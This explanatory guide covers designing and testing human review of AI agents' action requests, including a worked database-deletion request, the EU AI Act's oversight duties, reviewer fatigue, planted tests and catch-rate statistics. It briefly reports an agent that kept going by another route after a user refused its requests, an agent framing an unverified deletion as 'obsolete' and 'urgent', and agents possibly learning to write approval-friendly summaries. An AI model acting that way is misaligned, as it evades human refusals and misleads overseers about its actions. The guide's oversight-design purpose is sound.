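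A review request may also need to offer more choices than approve and reject. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a person who had refused several of Codex's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting their refusals. The researchers propose separate answers for refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, "don't read my password file" still lets the agent get the password elsewhere, while "don't do anything that needs my password" rules that out. Some participants in the first Magentic-UI study also wanted to be able to suggest an alternative to the agent's proposal.

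### The database deletion, written twice

At 9 a.m., the server company's disk has 4 gigabytes free. The agent compressed the old logs overnight, and the disk will now fill up at 11. The table compares a poor request to delete the database copy with one that follows the template.

| Field | Poor request | Better request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | rm /data/old/customers.dump | Permanently delete one file (command available) |
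| Target | The path in the command | customers.dump on server db-04: a copy of the customer database, 14 months old, 600 GB on a 1,000 GB disk |
| Reason | "Removing obsolete backup to free disk space" | The agent's explanation: "The disk is nearly full and this is the largest old file." |
| Instruction it rests on | Missing | "Free up space on db-04, but keep anything we still need." (Maintenance lead, yesterday, 4:10 p.m.) |
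| Effect | "Frees space" | Frees 600 GB. The oldest customer data left in any backup would be 11 months old. |
| Reversibility | Missing | Nobody can undo this. No other backup contains the file. |
| What was checked | Missing | Backup list, 8:55 a.m.: no second copy. Access log, 8:55 a.m.: a monthly report read this file at 2 a.m. today. |
| What is unknown | Missing | Who owns the file, and whether anyone needs data more than 11 months old. The agent assumed that nobody does. |
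| Alternatives | Missing | Move the file to cheaper storage for 90 days: takes 90 minutes, frees the same space, costs about $100 to restore. Or add storage to the server. |
| Deadline and default | "Urgent" | 9:30 a.m., to leave time for the move before the disk fills at 11. Without an answer, the file stays and the on-call engineer adds storage. |
| Answers | Approve (recommended), Refuse | Delete, Move for 90 days, Refuse this deletion, Keep this file intact by any route |

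The word "obsolete" in the poor request is the agent's guess, though everything else could be accurate. A reviewer could confirm that the file exists, that it is old and that the disk is nearly full, then approve the deletion. The recommendation and the word "urgent" both encourage approval.

The better request shows that the company would lose all customer data more than 11 months old and that something used the file that morning. It doesn't mention the migration, because the software can't determine that it matters. A reviewer who remembers the migration would probably see the danger at once. One who doesn't has two specific questions to ask and can choose the move in the meantime, which also follows the instruction to "keep anything we still need."

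The deadline leaves enough time for the slowest alternative, moving the file. If the deadline had been 11 a.m., when the disk fills, a reviewer who opened the request at 10:30 would have been too late to move the file.

The better request takes about a minute to read, which fits within the company's 2-minute review but leaves little time to look anything up. The company should allow more time for a deletion that could cost $50,000. For an action that is easy to undo, four fields would be enough: the action, the target, the effect and how to reverse it. If every request used all ten fields, most of them would contain the same text each time, and reviewers would soon stop reading the field that mentions the 2 a.m. report.

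## Running the review team and testing what it catches

Even the better request for the database copy won't help if the reviewer doesn't know what the backups are for, has no time to ask, or expects trouble for refusing. The server company therefore has to choose its reviewers carefully, limit their workload and test what they catch.

### Who should review

A reviewer has to know the system well enough to notice what a request leaves out. Someone hired only to answer requests would see the database copy as an old file on a full disk. Nobody knows every system, so the company should also list who owns each set of data and let reviewers hold a request while they ask the owner.

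The schedule has to include time for reviewers to ask questions. If one request in 20 takes 15 minutes instead of 2, the average review time rises to 2.65 minutes, and one reviewer can keep fewer than five agents busy instead of six.

Reviewers also need the authority to make binding refusals. Suppose a team lead can take a refused request to a second reviewer, and then to a third. If each reviewer independently catches half of harmful requests, at least one of the three will approve a given harmful request 87.5% of the time. A refusal should therefore stand until someone responsible for the data overrules it in writing.

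*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that reviewers not benefit from the approvals they give, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The first recommendation is hard to follow because the person who gave the agent its task knows the most about it and also wants it done. The server company could have that person set the task's limits and have someone else decide on irreversible actions. To follow the second, it could stop counting how many requests each reviewer clears. It could also require a one-line reason for approving an irreversible action, so that approving takes some effort, as refusing already does.

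### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. An agent that frees disk space at an ordinary company probably doesn't count as high-risk, but the same company's agent for sorting job applications could.

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must enable the people who oversee it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

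- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has duties of its own. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Neither article sets a maximum workload or a minimum catch rate.

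The requirement on over-reliance may achieve little by itself, because training and instructions haven't reliably prevented automation bias. Reviewers who are warned about it daily could still approve nearly every request.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. Both people may still be relying on the same images and information.

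These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

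Without standards, it is unclear how a company would prove that its oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This takes few resources, but a team with a catch rate of 13.6% could meet every requirement on the list. The auditor could instead have overseers monitor the system for a set time and count how many errors they catch. This tests oversight directly, but it needs people who can design such studies, and the results may not hold in another workplace or after a change of staff or software.

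Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using tests where a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. They also warn that some requirements, mainly fairness, have no agreed right answer to test against. The server company has an easier problem, since people can usually agree that deleting the only copy of a database is a mistake.

### Session limits, breaks and rotation

Europe's 20-minute limit on airport X-ray screening, an obvious model for limiting reviewers' hours, has a weak basis. Buser and colleagues report that it didn't come from research on X-ray images and probably came from studies of simpler watching tasks. They surveyed the screeners who had worked longer sessions, and those who answered said that the work became difficult after 39 minutes on average and that about 32 minutes was ideal.

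The airport figures are also a reason not to copy a fixed number of requests. Screeners in the longer sessions looked at about 250 images per session and usually didn't catch less over time, while Anthropic's testers did worst after only 50 prompts. Part of the difference may be that the screeners saw about five planted threats in each session and got immediate feedback on them, practice the testers didn't have.

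*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that doctors reading breast X-rays mostly performed better later in a session, whereas radar operators get worse. It notes that a tumour stays on the screen while a radar blip disappears, that doctors choose how long to look, and that they may care more about the result. A review request also stays on the screen, but how long a reviewer can spend on it depends on the queue.

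The server company could start with one-hour review sessions, or about 24 requests with six agents, followed by other work. Someone else has to cover the queue while the reviewer does that work. The one-hour limit is a guess to adjust once the company has its own results.

Rotating reviewers between systems gives them variety, but a reviewer who changes systems every week may never learn which old files matter. Rotating them between reviewing and maintaining the same servers by hand would be better, and might also preserve the skills they need for review.

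### Does overseeing agents erode skill?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", building on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. To judge an agent's work, a person has to understand the task, know what is happening and think critically about it. People keep these abilities by using them, but the agent now does the work that exercised them. As agents become more capable, people step in less often and are less prepared when they do. New staff may never acquire these abilities.

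Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may train agents on people's approvals or judge them by how often users reject their work. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and simple-looking plans. This would make the agents' work even easier to approve without making the agents safer.

The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence of lasting skill loss among people who review AI agents' actions. The article is a position paper with no new experiment. It draws on research about older automation, a review of students who use AI chatbots, interviews with developers, and complaints from a blog and Reddit. It also cites a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. That could mean they were doing less of the work at the time, and it doesn't show that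 they had become worse writers.

To show that reviewers lose skill, researchers would have to follow them for months and test how well they do the work unaided at the start and end. Mitchell and colleagues describe no such study of people who approve agents' actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI is either controlled studies with artificial tasks or conceptual arguments, and that little research examines how people oversee AI in their jobs.

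Practice with feedback can also improve oversight, as it did for the participants who checked code in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. They improved during a single study, which doesn't rule out a slow loss of skill over years, but it suggests that feedback could counteract some of that loss.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as a plan unfolds. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't manage it. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because a reader needs the same critical judgement to use an explanation. They add that no interface can fix a job that leaves people exhausted or unqualified.

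Many of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose are worth trying even if the theory turns out to be wrong. Reviewers could regularly do the underlying task without AI, write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, shifts, training and tests with known errors. They haven't tested the full set of measures, and a few are new proposals. They also note early evidence that users like a system less when it reduces over-reliance.

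For the server company, half a day of manual maintenance a month would take about 2.5% of an engineer's working time. An engineer who frees disk space by hand has to find out which backups exist and who uses them, and a reviewer needs the same knowledge to judge the database request. The benefit to review is unproven, but the work takes little time and the company would have someone who could run the servers if the agents failed.

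### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose two people review every request and either can refuse it. If each catches 13.6% of harmful requests and their judgments are independent, together they catch about 25% (1 − 0.864 × 0.864). If each caught half, together they would catch 75%.

Two colleagues reading the same request won't be independent, because they can miss the same thing for the same reason. Suppose only one in five harmful requests contains any sign of the harm, and each reviewer notices that sign 68% of the time. Each reviewer then catches 13.6% of harmful requests, and together they catch only 18%. Adding more reviewers could not raise this above 20%, because the other 80% of harmful requests contain no sign for them to notice.

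Reviewers may also rely on each other. The first may approve a doubtful request because the second will check it, and the second may see the first approval and assume the work is done. If this lowered each person's catch rate from 13.6% to 7%, the pair would catch no more than one reviewer working alone, even though two names on every approval would make the review look more careful.

The second review also delays work and increases wrongful refusals. In the queue model, the response time is 2.3 minutes when two reviewers share the requests from six agents, and 8.1 minutes when both have to approve every request, one after the other. The delay to a 2-hour task with 12 pauses rises from 27 minutes to 97. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests, independently of the other, the pair refuses nearly 10%.

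A second review is worthwhile if it catches enough of the harmful requests that the first reviewer misses. Of the company's network changes, 1 in 100 is harmful and costs $20,000, and the rest are worth $500 each. If the first reviewer catches half of the harmful changes, a second review costs about $30 per request in time and false refusals, and prevents $50 of harm per request if it catches half of those the first missed. To break even, it has to catch about 30% of them, which might not happen if the two reviewers are colleagues with the same training and the same screen.

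The company would gain more from a second reviewer who knows something the first doesn't. For the database copy, that could be whoever owns the customer data, since another maintenance engineer would probably have the same knowledge gap. Each reviewer should decide before seeing the other's answer. Because the double check takes extra reviewer time, the company should keep it for irreversible actions that are too valuable to forbid.

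### Planted test requests

If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the company would wait years for enough real cases to measure a catch rate. Real bombs and guns are also rare at airports, so airports test screeners with pictures of weapons inserted into the X-ray images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the pictures also give screeners more threats to find and regular feedback. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum standard must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

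A planted test request must have no real action behind it. When the reviewer answers, the software should record the answer, reveal that the request was a test and send nothing to the agent or the server. If the test replaced a real request, the reviewer must then see the real one. Buser and colleagues describe the same precaution at their airport, where staff rescreened every bag that had been shown with a planted image. Before planting any requests, the company should use a harmless file to confirm that approving a test can't run anything. It should also keep test answers out of any data that trains a screener.

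Reviewers should know that tests exist, but not when they will come. They should also have a firm rule to treat every request as real. Otherwise a reviewer could approve a dangerous deletion because they assumed that anything so bad must be a test.

**Realism.** Fake threats can be easy to recognise as fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from the screeners' own airport. After adjusting for how the images were chosen, the researchers found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was much more common among loose items in a tray (65%) than in bags (8%). If screeners learn to look for the flaws, their catch rate will overstate how many real weapons they would find, and they may search less carefully for real ones.

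Reviewers would easily spot a request to wipe a production server as a test if it appeared in the middle of routine log tidying. The server company would do better to adapt requests that its reviewers have refused or regretted approving, and to plant them in tasks where they could plausibly arise. The supporting evidence has to be realistic too, because a careful reviewer who opens the backup list and can't find the file mentioned in the request will know it is a test. Each harmful test should be paired with a similar-looking harmless one, so the company can tell whether reviewers recognise danger or just refuse anything unusual.

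Planted images made up about 2% of what screeners saw in Buser and colleagues' study. At that rate, the server company's reviewer, who gets about 194 requests a day from six agents, would see about four tests a day, taking eight minutes in total. A user with a single agent would see fewer than one a day.

Four tests a day would raise the share of harmful-looking requests about twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2.1%. That should help reviewers stay alert, though *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that people find a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. More tests might help, but they would take more time and could make reviewers refuse more harmless requests. The tests should also cover several kinds of harm, because practice on one kind may do little to help reviewers catch the others.

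### How many tests a catch rate needs

Suppose the reviewers refuse 40 of 50 planted harmful requests, a catch rate of 80%. Fifty is a small sample, so the company should report a range as well. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the interval is about 67% to 89%. At four harmful tests a day, 50 tests take about 13 working days. Narrowing the interval to 76–84% would take 400 tests, or about five months.

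Smaller groups give even less information. If reviewers catch 22 of 25 tests early in their sessions and 18 of 25 late, the observed catch rate falls from 88% to 72%. But the 95% range for the difference runs from a 38-point fall to a 6-point rise, so the reviewers' underlying catch rate may not have fallen.

The same problem makes it risky to judge individuals. Suppose ten reviewers all have a true catch rate of 80%, and the company retrains anyone who catches fewer than 14 of 20 tests. Each reviewer has a 9% chance of failing through bad luck, and there is a 60% chance that at least one will fail. Extra training does little harm, but disciplining people on this basis would punish some good reviewers.

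These intervals account only for chance variation. If the tests are easier than real cases, the measured catch rate will be too high, even with 400 tests.

### What to measure

Planting requests in the reviewers' queue doesn't test the whole system, since some harmful actions never reach it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws earlier and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the people. Suppose the server company plants 100 harmful actions in a test copy of its system, and its standing rules and screener allow 10 before any person sees them. If the other 90 go to reviewers who catch 80%, the system stops 72 of the 100.

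The company also needs to measure the reviewers' own catch rate. If a screener blocks 89% of harmful actions and reviewers catch half of the rest, the system stops 94.5%. If the reviewers' rate falls to 5%, the system still stops 89.6%, which looks respectable, so the loss would become obvious only when the screener failed.

The company should track at least these measures:

| Measure | How to get it | What it can hide |
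|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of planted harmful requests that reviewers refuse | An 80% average could be 40 of 40 leaked passwords and 0 of 10 deletions |
| Whole-system catch rate | Share of harmful actions planted before the screener that anything stops | A good screener can make up for poor reviewers |
| False refusals | Harmless twins refused, plus a sample of real refusals that the task's owner checks | Work that agents gave up on, or that people stopped asking agents to do |
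| Decision time | Time from opening a request to answering it | The reviewer may have been at lunch, or may have read quickly because the case was familiar |
| Results by position | Catch rate early and late in a session | Late results may come from different people or harder requests |
| Response time | Wait plus review time, including the slowest tenth | Reviewers may be rushing, or requests may be skipping review |

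Decision time alone can mislead a company about whether a review interface works. Reviewers were faster with the new interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, but their accuracy barely changed.

Response time also leaves out harm that someone finds later. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* suggests splitting the full delay into the time from action to alert, from alert to review, and from review to repair. Suppose an agent makes a bad configuration change at midnight, the monitor flags it at 12:05, a person reads the alert at 9 a.m. and the repair is complete at 9:30. Almost all of the delay occurs because nobody is awake to read the alert, so a faster monitor wouldn't help.

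The company should also examine faults in work it has already approved. For AI-generated research work, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording whether a person reviewed each output, how much AI helped with the review, what defects appeared, how severe they were and when someone found them. The company could use these records to identify kinds of fault that always surface after approval. The records can't replace planted tests, because real faults are rare. If the server company rechecked 20 random requests a week, it would find about one harmful request a year.

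All this measurement is also workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure. For example, a reviewer who must spend a minimum time on each decision can leave the request open and look at something else. The company should tell reviewers what it records, and use the results mainly to change workloads and review requests.

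### When to cut the load or stop

Mitchell and colleagues suggest signs that a reviewer's attention is fading. The reviewer may decide faster while approving the same share of requests, or spend no longer on complex requests than on simple ones. They may also disagree with the agent less often as the session goes on, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign can have another explanation, such as a run of easy requests, so the company should check the reviewer's results on the planted tests before drawing a conclusion.

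It shouldn't wait for reviewers to report the problem. In an early 12-person study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants accepted plausible results without checking them thoroughly and realised this only afterwards. Reviewers should still be able to pause the queue whenever they feel they can't keep up, and nobody should ask them to make up the time.

If the catch rate falls late in sessions, or requests regularly miss their deadlines, the company should send fewer requests. It can run fewer agents, shorten sessions, or make more actions reversible so that they don't need approval. Telling reviewers to concentrate harder or work faster would not fix the cause.

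Some signs justify stopping irreversible actions altogether until the company finds the cause:

- A reviewer approves a harmful irreversible action that the request described clearly.
- Reviewers approve requests in five seconds that take a minute to read.
- Reviewers miss three planted tests in a row.
- An action runs without the approval it needed.

The third sign will produce some false alarms. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 80% has about a 27% chance of missing three in a row somewhere in 50 tests. The company can accept that if a stop causes little disruption. A stop would set irreversible actions to "never" for a day or two while the agents continue with work that people can undo, and the database copy would stay where it is.
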